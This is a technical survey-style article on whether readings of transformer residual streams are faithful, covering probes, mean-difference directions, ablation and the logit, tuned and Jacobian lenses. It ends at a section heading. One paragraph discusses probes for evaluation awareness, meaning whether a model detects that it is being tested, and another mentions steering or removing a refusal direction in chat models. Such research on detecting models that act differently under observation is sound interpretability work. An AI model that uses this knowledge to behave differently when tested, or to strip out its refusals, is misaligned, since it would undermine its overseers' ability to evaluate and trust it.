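# Faithfulness of interpretable structure extracted from transformer residual streams

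## The residual stream and four meanings of a faithful reading

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. For each token in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and revises it layer by layer. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, try to turn this list into something a person can follow, such as a label like "plural subject", a handful of words, an English sentence or a geometric shape.

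People who ask whether such a reading is faithful often mean different things. Some want to know whether the numbers contain the labelled information, and others want to know whether the model uses it. Evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for the other. Distinguishing them requires some technical background, starting with where the numbers come from.

### One token's way through the model

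The unfinished sentence "The key next to the cabinets" should continue with "is", not "are". The model predicts the next word at the last token, "cabinets" (assuming the word is one token). It first looks that token up in an embedding matrix, W_E, and gets a vector of a few hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream. It identifies the word "cabinets" but contains no information about "key".

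Each layer then adds two things to it. An attention block takes a linear projection of the stream at this and earlier positions, weights the positions, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current one. No other step carries information between tokens, so the fact that "key" is singular can reach "cabinets" only through attention. An MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the results through a nonlinear function in a large set of units called neurons, and adds a linear combination of those back. Neither block overwrites anything. After the last layer the stream is a plain sum:

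h_final = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

A fixed unembedding matrix, W_U, turns this vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Models also rescale the vector before they use it, but the formulas here omit that step.

With no layers, the model reduces to the product W_U W_E, which can only capture which token tends to follow which; for "cabinets" that would presumably favour "are". In a full model, this direct path remains as one term in the sum, and the layers have to outweigh it. Whatever a block adds also stays in the stream until a later block cancels it, and the stream has limited space. Elhage and colleagues (2021) estimate that in a 50-layer model, the neurons before layer 25 outnumber the dimensions of the stream by about a hundred to one. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations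 Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the stream as a shared memory and makes heavy use of the Jacobian, the matrix that gives a first-order approximation of how a small change in one vector changes a later one.

### Directions, features and superposition

The value of the stream on a particular input is an activation, written h. Interpreting h one coordinate at a time rarely works, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would give entirely different coordinates but the same outputs. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are unit vectors v in the space of activations, and measure the component of h along v with the dot product v·h.

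Researchers hope to find features along directions in the residual stream, but no definition of "feature" satisfies everyone. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first, "any function of the input", includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "a property humans understand", excludes anything a model has discovered and people have not. The paper tentatively adopts the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admits that this is slightly circular. The common core is that the model itself represents the property, as opposed to an observer being able to compute it from the activations.

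The linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on have strengths x₁, x₂, x₃ and directions v₁, v₂, v₃, then

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + …

The linear representation hypothesis requires only the last step, from feature strengths to activation, to be linear; the features themselves can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the text. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, which says that all features are represented linearly, from a weak one, which says that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle, while the weak version is nearly impossible to refute. They therefore recommend tying every claim to a given model, layer, feature definition and dataset. One case they cite shows why the feature definition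 matters. In a small transformer trained on Othello games, linear classifiers for "black" and "white" pieces were only 62–75% accurate. Classifiers for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% at one middle layer, although the model's activations had not changed.

If the directions had to be perpendicular, a stream with d dimensions could hold d features. Superposition is the storing of more features than that, on directions that overlap slightly. The simplest picture has three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

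v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of the three feature directions is −0.5. Suppose only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, so that h = v₁. The dot products of h with the three directions are then 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative values are interference from feature 1 in the measurements of the inactive features. Setting negative values to zero removes this interference and gives the correct strengths, 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel and every measurement is zero. The arrangement works well only if features are sparse, meaning that they are seldom active together.

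Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. When the features were dense, a network trained to represent five features in two dimensions gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Higher-dimensional spaces have room for far more features, because the number of directions that fit with a fixed small overlap grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear how much of the toy networks' tidy geometry carries over to real language models.

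### Three ways to intervene

Measuring v·h is only observation, so to find out whether a direction matters, researchers change the activation partway through a run and let the remaining layers compute from the changed value. Most experiments use one of three edits.

Ablation removes a direction:

h → h − (v·h)v

Since v has length 1, v·h is the amount of v in h. The edited activation has a dot product of zero with v and is unchanged in every perpendicular direction. But the edit may change the measurements of other features whose directions are not perpendicular to v. In the 120-degree picture, if only feature 2 is active, ablating v₁ lowers the measurement for feature 2 from 1 to 0.75, even though feature 1 was inactive.

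Steering adds a multiple of a direction, whatever the activation held before, with the number α setting strength and sign:

h → h + αv

Patching needs two inputs, a base b and a source s:

h_b → h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span some subspace, and PPᵀ projects onto it. The patched activation matches the source inside the subspace and the base outside it. If P has a single column v, the formula moves the base along v until its dot product with v equals the source's. For example, if a number direction measures 3 on a singular sentence and −2 on a plural one, patching the plural value into the singular sentence shifts the activation by −5v. If P is the identity matrix, patching replaces the entire activation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call such edits interchange interventions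 when they insert values that the network takes on some other input. Ablation and steering may insert values that the network doesn't take on any input.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a direction for measuring a property and a direction for changing it are different mathematical objects, though both are stored as d numbers. Under a change of coordinates h′ = Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, but the weights w of a linear classifier must become A⁻ᵀw (the transposed inverse of A, times w) to give the same measurements. So the best direction for measuring grammatical number in an activation need not be the best one for changing it. Their example is a study by Arditi and colleagues of how chat models refuse requests, which added a vector to activations and, in a separate edit, projected the same vector out. The effect of adding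 a vector depends on its length and sign, whereas projecting it out depends only on the line it lies along. Both edits worked, and the study reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction.

### Four claims about one reading

Someone who reads "the subject is singular" off an activation may be claiming any of four things.

1. The information is present: from h alone one can recover the property better than by guessing.
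2. The description accounts for the activation: from the description one can rebuild something close to h.
3. The model uses the information: a change to it changes the output in the way the description implies.
4. The description follows the same computation: its intermediate steps correspond to intermediate states of the network, and respond to changes as those do.

The presence of grammatical number is easy to establish. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers on BERT, a 12-layer transformer that predicts a blanked-out word from the words on both sides. At nouns, the classifiers removed nearly all uncertainty about number in every layer. This is not very surprising, because "key" and "keys" are different words, so a vector that identifies the word also identifies its number.

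Such a classifier accounts for very little of the activation. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, and two that agree on number can disagree about everything else. The usual measure here is explained variance, which compares the error of the rebuilt activation ĥ with the error of always guessing the mean:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

A bare singular-or-plural label should score close to 0. But a high score does not show that the parts of the description are the model's own features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and ran four designs of sparse autoencoder on them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds an activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs reached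 an explained variance of 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all among the most frequent. A description like this could rebuild most of an activation without having an entry for singular or plural.

A model doesn't necessarily use the information that a classifier can read from its activations. When Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number from the subject noun's activation in BERT, the model got worse at choosing the verb form only if they did so at layer 8 or below. Erasing it at higher layers did no harm, although a classifier could read the noun's number from the intact activations there almost without error. At the position of the masked verb, erasure did harm only after layer 9. By then the number information had moved to that position, and the model no longer used what remained at the noun.

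Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, got a stronger result by reversing grammatical number instead of erasing it. In an eight-dimensional subspace, they multiplied the subtracted part of the ablation formula by a factor of up to 5, where 1 erases number and 2 gives the mirror image. Applied to every position at layer 8, the edit turned a model that was right 91.7% of the time into one that was wrong 84.6% of the time. If the edit had only erased number or broken the model, accuracy should have fallen to about 50%, with no systematic preference for the wrong verb. To check for side effects, they made the same edit to words that have no number, and BERT's predictions for those words did not suffer. An edit along eight random dimensions made BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, about 53 times worse.

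The same paper also shows that an intervention can appear to have no effect because its directions were fitted at the wrong position. In layers 10–12, the reversal had no effect when the number directions were fitted to activations at the subject. When they were fitted at the verb's position instead, the reversal reduced accuracy at layer 12 to 7.6%.

The structure can be simpler in larger models. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) found a single late-layer axis that governs subject-verb agreement in each of six pretrained models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. For "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the activation along this axis cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Schiffman scores agreement by how often a plural prompt produces a stronger preference for plural verbs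 than a singular prompt does, so chance is 0.5. The score was at least 0.91 when only the axis was kept and at most 0.25 when it was removed. If removing the axis had simply erased the number information, one would expect a score of 0.5, so something outside the axis was probably still pushing towards the wrong verb.

That leaves the claim about computation, and here Geiger and colleagues supply an exact condition, which they call causal abstraction. Write down the proposed algorithm as a set of variables and rules: find the subject, set N to its number, choose the verb that matches N. Then fix a translation τ from states of the network to values of those variables, and a matching ω from edits of the network to edits of the algorithm. The description is correct if

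τ(network run with edit i) = algorithm run with edit ω(i)

for every edit i that the matching covers. Setting N to "plural" in the algorithm must give the same result as patching in the corresponding part of a plural sentence's activation, and this has to hold for the intermediate variables as well as for the final verb.

BERT meets the claim of use but fails this one if the algorithm has the verb's position look up its subject directly. When Lasri and colleagues blocked attention from the verb's position to the subject, accuracy fell by only about 10 percentage points. When they blocked attention from all positions to the subject, it fell by 40, so most of the information had reached the verb's position through other words. Hao and Linzen found something similar in sentences like "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. Reversing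 number at both the subject and "admires" still had no effect, because BERT had spread the information over further positions.

In much smaller models, the direct route can be the one the model uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on artificial agreement sentences, from four different random starts. Blocking the one link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of the four models. The fourth was just as good at the task and evidently did it some other way. In their main experiments, on nested brackets, nesting depth was readable from the residual stream. Ablating it did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, while blocking attention to the matching bracket reduced it by about 97 points. Yet edits inside the attention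 computation indicated that the readable directions did help to steer that attention. An ablation that changes nothing therefore shows that the model can do the task without a direction, but the model may still use that direction when it is available.

### Why every test is indirect

Faithful reading is difficult because a pretrained model doesn't come with a list of its features. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the text, but it doesn't record what any direction stands for. "Singular" and "plural", for example, are categories from grammar. A classifier that finds them shows that activations vary with those categories, but it doesn't show whether the model has a unit that matches either one.

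Behaviour alone cannot show whether a reading of a model's internals is faithful, because different internals can produce the same behaviour. Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers on one simple random process with four states. All three came close to the best possible accuracy. Their weights were almost unrelated, and the three-dimensional subspaces that carried the task information were nearly perpendicular to one another, although the information itself matched almost perfectly across the models.

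Without a list of a model's true features, researchers test methods in other ways. They plant features in artificial data and see whether a method finds them, choose tasks such as bracket matching whose hidden variables they can calculate, compare a method with a version of it that has random parts, or edit activations and observe the output. Each approach relies on an assumption. Korznikov and colleagues, for instance, planted sparse features that lie along directions, as the superposition hypothesis describes, and a method could pass on such data and still fail on a model whose features have another shape. But planting the features made it possible to count how many were found. On a real model's activations, they could have measured the 0.71 but not the 7–9%.

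## Directions found with labelled examples: probes and mean differences

Researchers can look for a model's features by starting from labelled inputs. For example, they might take a thousand statements known to be true or false, record the activation each one produces, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. The two standard methods, probes and mean differences, can give quite different directions from the same data.

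### Two directions from one set of labels

A linear probe is a classifier with one weight per coordinate of the activation. In its most common form, logistic regression, it computes

p(true) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Researchers then measure accuracy on examples that they kept out of training, and take w, scaled to length 1, as the probe's direction.

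The difference in means involves no training. It is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

The direction d depends only on the centres of the two groups, whereas w also depends on how the activations scatter around those centres (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026).

An example with two coordinates shows how much the scatter can matter. Suppose the positive examples average (1, 0) and the negative ones (−1, 0), so that the groups differ only in the first coordinate. Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, which means that they tend to be high or low together. The mean difference is (2, 0), which points along (1, 0). For groups with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has weights

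w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The inverse of Σ is 1/0.36 times a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −0.8 elsewhere, so w points along (1, −0.8). Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression finds this direction if the covariances are equal and the data are unlimited.

The second coordinate has a weight of −0.8 because it is correlated with the noise in the first, even though it does not predict the label on its own. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate cuts the variance within each group from 1 to 0.36 and leaves the gap between the group means at 2. If the groups are normally distributed, accuracy rises from 84% to 95%.

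But the weights are a poor guide to what distinguishes the groups. The second weight is negative even though, on average, the groups have the same second coordinate. Using the weights to edit an example also works poorly. Adding 1.22 times (1, −0.8) to the average negative example gives (0.22, −0.98), which the classifier scores the same as the average positive example, but the first coordinate has moved only 61% of the way to the positive average. Adding the mean difference moves it all the way and leaves the second coordinate unchanged. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, a study of brain scans, deals with the same problem by multiplying a classifier's weights by the covariance matrix of its inputs, a correction due to Haufe and colleagues. In this example, the correction turns (1, −0.8) into a multiple of (1, 0), the direction of the mean difference.

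A probe is better for detecting a property in data like its training data, while the mean difference is usually the better first guess for changing that property. Marks and Tegmark compared the two in LLaMA-2 models. They computed directions from statements about cities, then added them to activations while the model judged false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the probe's direction scored 0.13 and the mean difference scored 0.77, although both methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, and the probe did better at making true statements look false.

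A weakness of the mean difference is that it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. When Marks and Tegmark computed one from text with likely and unlikely endings, without regard to truth, it still scored 0.70 in the smaller model. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so a successful edit there doesn't show which of the two it changed.

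### What a high score leaves open

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021) reports another case like the unused number information in BERT's upper layers. Probes could recover properties from trained models well above chance even when the researchers had added those properties to the data as random noise. The probe may also have learned the task itself. Activations usually identify the current word, so a flexible classifier can memorise a label for every word.

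Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do by memorising. They trained probes to tag parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the probes again. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy is very weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Accuracy and selectivity ranked ELMo's layers differently, with the first layer slightly higher on accuracy but the second higher on selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

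*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation.

Current studies mostly still use randomised controls, but randomise something closer to the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. Probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes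 beat the control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Shuffling labels cannot reveal whether a probe relies on a second property that varies with the true labels, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both properties. This matters for probes of evaluation awareness, which try to tell from activations whether a model is facing a test or a real user. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that such probes easily score close to 100% when the test items look like benchmark questions and the rest look like casual chat. It therefore rewrites the texts so that each format occurs with each label. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead compares its probe with random directions, which score near 0.5 in all six models. This comparison shows that separating the two classes requires a particular direction, but not what that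 direction represents.

Other checks address the same gap. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark in training, requires the probe to beat the strongest classifier built from surface differences between the texts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) excludes whole types of scenario from the training data. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) notes that random labels are a weaker test for mean differences taken from one dataset and applied to another, because the direction was not fitted to the data it classifies.

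Sometimes the competing property is the model's own answer. According to *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), directions for concepts such as correctness and safety follow the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. When the labels conflicted with those probabilities, the direction's effect could reverse.

### Removing what a probe finds

None of these checks shows that the model uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing the information. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, projected out the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

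A probe could detect the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Removing all 36 directions that carried this information changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse part of speech, which took 264 directions, lowered it to 61.9%, while removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property lowered word-prediction accuracy. But six is a small sample, and for one property the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which left little basis for comparison.

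The two-coordinate example shows why the method needs so many rounds. Projecting out the probe's direction, (1, −0.8), leaves a difference between the groups that a new probe can use to reach 68% accuracy. Projecting out the mean difference leaves only the second coordinate, in which the groups are identical, so one step is enough. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tested mean projection and LEACE on real activations. LEACE is a formula for the smallest edit that prevents every linear classifier from telling the groups apart. Mean projection and LEACE both passed the paper's control tests in two settings, and the original method did not.

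In their main experiment, Elazar and colleagues edited the last layer, so the edit could affect only the step that converts activations into words. When they removed information about phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers, with the target word masked, the predictions did get somewhat worse. BERT seems to use this information in earlier layers but not at the end.

### Two experiments with brackets

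Bracket sequences allow a cleaner test, because researchers can calculate every hidden variable. Depth is the number of brackets open after each token, so in ([{}]) it is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. Sharma and colleagues trained their two-layer transformers on sequences with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, using residual streams of 16, 32 and 64 dimensions. The models chose the right closing bracket 98.2–100% of the time even when the matching opening bracket was at least 10 positions back. Four harder versions of the task had up to 40 bracket types and a depth of up to 18.

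A linear regression on the last layer's activations predicted depth with a correlation of 0.67 and accounted for 44% of its variation (71–89% in the harder versions). On sequences deeper than those used for fitting, the correlation fell to 0.38 and the predictions were worse than always guessing the mean. The other variable was distance, the number of steps between two tokens in the tree of nested brackets. Sharma and colleagues fitted a linear map into 32 dimensions to make the gap between two mapped activations equal this distance. The correlation was 0.35, and even on familiar data the predictions were worse than always guessing the mean. They describe both variables as strongly decodable, which overstates the result for distance.

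They then ablated the distance probe's subspace, a few dimensions at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating random subspaces of the same size.

| Dimensions removed, of 64 | Points lost, distance subspace | Points lost, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |
| 64 | 93.1 | 95.9 |

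The last row removes the entire stream in both columns, so the difference there is noise. The result is striking up to eight dimensions. Removing a random subspace takes away a little of everything, including whatever records the bracket type, and the probe's subspace evidently contains almost none of that information. The results are less clear from 16 dimensions on. The losses varied between runs by about as much as their average, and removing 32 dimensions, which is everything the probe reads, caused a loss of 46 points. Sharma and colleagues take the table to rule out that the model uses distance in a form spread over many dimensions. The table doesn't seem to support that conclusion, because with half the stream gone we can't tell which missing information did the harm.

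The attention results were much clearer. In the second layer, closing brackets put about 98% of their attention on their matching opening brackets. Blocking that link caused the 97-point loss in the harder versions, whereas blocking a random link caused a loss of only 1.4 points. The researchers also corrupted an opening bracket and patched in activations from the clean sequence at the closing one. This repaired nothing until the patch was made after the second layer's attention, when it repaired everything. The architecture guarantees the full repair, because all later steps then match the clean run, but the failure of the earlier patches shows that the bracket type reaches the closing bracket through the second layer's attention.

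The evidence that the decoded directions help direct this attention is weaker. Attention compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier ones. When Sharma and colleagues removed eight of the probe's dimensions from the queries and keys, attention to the partner fell by 78 percentage points. They give no comparison with random dimensions for this edit, and the table suggests that one was badly needed. They fitted the probes to the output of the final block and appear to have made the small ablations there too, after all attention had been computed. This is a plausible reason why those ablations had almost no effect when the edit to the queries and keys did.

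Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, appears to find the opposite. The model has one layer and four attention heads. Its input interleaves up to eight independent bracket sequences, as in ( [ ) ], and it must output the set of tokens that may come next. Singh trained a probe for the depth of each bracket type, extracted the direction along which the probe's scores vary most, and ablated it. The share of sequences with every position correct fell from 100% to nearly zero, while ablating random directions had no effect.

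However, Singh passed the ablated activations only through the output head, a linear layer with a threshold, and did not re-run the transformer. The experiment shows that the output head depends on the direction. This is expected, because a closing bracket is allowed exactly when the depth of its own type is above zero, so the head has to be a kind of depth probe itself. The experiment does not test whether attention and the MLP use depth, and Singh names edits inside the network as the next step. The scoring also magnifies the damage, because a single error makes a whole sequence count as wrong. With independent errors at only 5% of positions, about 8% of 50-token sequences would be entirely correct.

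The two studies are compatible because depth determines the answer in Singh's task but not in the other study's task, where the answer is a bracket type.

### When an ablation changes nothing

If an ablation changes nothing, the model may have a second copy of the information, or the researchers may have removed only part of the first. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that ablating a single direction is "not a necessity test", and the 68% in the two-coordinate example illustrates this. Comparing the damage with that from ablating random subspaces doesn't help here, because it doesn't measure how much of the information is left.

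The obvious remedy is to train a new probe after the edit, both where the edit was made and in every later layer, because later layers can rebuild what was removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6–13 points of accuracy. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) guards against this by projecting the capitulation direction out at three points in every layer, so that no block can write it back. As a control, it also ablates a direction that had failed its earlier tests. If that changed the model's behaviour too, the edit would be doing general damage.

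If new probes stay at chance throughout and the behaviour doesn't change, this is fairly strong evidence that the model doesn't use the information, at least in linear form.

### Good detectors and good controls

The direction that best detects a property is often poor at changing it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat model Gemma 2-2B-it about invented places, such as the capital of Norlandia, and it made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. The mean difference also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less and invent more.

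Part of that perfect score may come from how the names look, since the length of a name's embedding vector alone gave 83% accuracy. However, a single attention head also distinguished obscure real names from familiar ones, which counts against this explanation. Control also failed less consistently than the title suggests. Galeone and colleagues built another detector from the unembedding rows of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", and adding it raised refusals from 60% to 85% on a set of 20 invented names.

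The angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one did not predict whether steering works, although they had hoped it would. A refusal direction, built from rows for words such as "cannot", had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "Unfortunately" detector and −0.06 with the mean difference (1 would mean the same direction). The cosine was just as small for a behaviour they could steer easily, which was whether the model wraps its output in code-formatting marks. There, one direction from the unembedding both detected the behaviour and switched it off every time, and the mean difference was nearly perpendicular to it. The two cases differed in how well the controlling direction also worked as a detector. It was nearly perfect for formatting but reached only about 0.7 for invented names.

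A probe direction can affect a model's behaviour even when most of its components don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truth probe direction that affected Gemma-2-9B's answers. Of the 100 latents most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Ablating latents on both lists flipped 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Ablating the same number from the probe's list alone flipped about 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%. This comparison favours the latents on both lists, because the researchers chose them partly for their effect on the answer. When they chose latents on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap shrank, with latents on both lists flipping 12.2% of the answers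 and those from the probe's list alone flipping 8.5%.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) has the broadest comparison of probes and mean differences, covering 50 concepts in four models. Moving an activation along a mean difference changed the output more than moving it the same distance along a probe's direction, and the typical sensitivity was 26.4% higher. Probes confined to directions with a strong effect on the output steered better than ordinary probes, and their accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

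## Reading intermediate layers through the output vocabulary

A probe can only find properties that someone has labeled. The model's vocabulary provides tens of thousands of labels without any training examples, because the unembedding matrix W_U turns the last residual-stream vector into a score for every token. If researchers apply W_U to a vector from a middle layer, they get a ranked list of tokens for that vector. They call such methods lenses, which differ mainly in how they translate a middle layer's coordinates into those of the last layer.

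### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, makes no translation at all. It computes

softmax(W_U norm(h))

where norm is the model's own rescaling step. This assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer. The assumption is reasonable late in the model, since each layer only adds to the stream and few additions remain.

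Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. For each layer, it learns a matrix and a bias vector, trained so that the resulting word probabilities match the model's final ones. It therefore allows coordinates to change from layer to layer, but treats the best translation as the one that best predicts the output. Researchers using these lenses found that predictions form gradually across layers, and that multilingual models pass through something close to English before producing another language, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*.

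The logit lens and the tuned lens both have trouble with intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Layer numbers here are percentages of the model's depth. One prompt required the model to work out "Mars" and then "red". The logit lens showed both words in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" only further down its list of predictions. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was almost the identity, and nearly all of its difference from the logit lens came from the bias. The bias is the same for every input, so the better predictions there give no information about the particular activation.

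### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a third method in July 2026, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It measures how the rest of the model responds to small changes in the activation. For a token position t in layer ℓ, they compute the Jacobian of the final residual stream at that position and at every later position t′. They then average over both positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

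J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

This gives one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix and apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Setting J_ℓ to the identity gives the logit lens. Averaging over prompts is meant to separate the model's general tendency to output a word from its use of the concept in one context. Averaging over later positions picks up words that the model may output eventually but not next. For example, after "Michael Jordan", a model may well have retrieved the concept of basketball, although "basketball" is an unlikely next word.

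Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a lens vector, a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one vocabulary token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of lens vectors can typically produce any activation, and in many different ways. For example, the three directions at 120 degrees sum to zero, so v₁ also equals 2v₁ + v₂ + v₃. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few lens vectors at a time, usually up to 25, with no negative weights, and call the set of all such combinations the J-space. A greedy algorithm picks a combination that fits the activation well, but another combination may fit about as well.

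The J-space is a very incomplete description of an activation. With as many lens vectors as are typically active, it explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions did. The case for the J-space therefore has to rest on experiments that change it and observe the effects.

### Why a Jacobian and a regression disagree

The tuned lens is a kind of regression. A regression would give the same answer as an averaged Jacobian if the final state were a linear function of the activation alone. By Stein's lemma, the two would also agree for a nonlinear function if the activations were normally distributed. But activations have extreme outliers, as Ostrow and colleagues point out, and the output also depends on other positions.

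A regression and the J-lens can rank different words first for the same activation. Suppose a number x measures how strongly "spider" is present, and x is 0 in most texts and 3 in the rest. The score for the word "spider" is x. The score for "8", the number of legs, is 0 when x is below 1, rises steeply between 1 and 2, and is 5 when x is above 2. The regression fits a line through the scores at x = 0 and x = 3. At x = 3 it gives "spider" a score of 3 and "8" a score of 5, so it ranks the answer first. The J-lens uses the slopes at those two points, which are 1 for "spider" and 0 for "8". At x = 3 it therefore gives scores of 3 and 0, and ranks the intermediate concept first.

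Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives essentially this explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. An infinitesimal change is too small to trigger the later computation that a strongly present concept would. The same example also shows a weakness of the Jacobian, which does not show that removing "spider" entirely would lower the score for "8" by 5.

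Another difference is that a regression is fitted only to the ways activations vary, whereas a Jacobian also includes responses to changes that ordinary text rarely produces. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) split each Jacobian in open models into a part along the surface on which activations lie and a part perpendicular to it. Much of the lens's explanatory power came from the perpendicular part, although the researchers had expected the part along the surface to matter most. This makes it harder to say why the lens works.

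### Which directions survive the averaging

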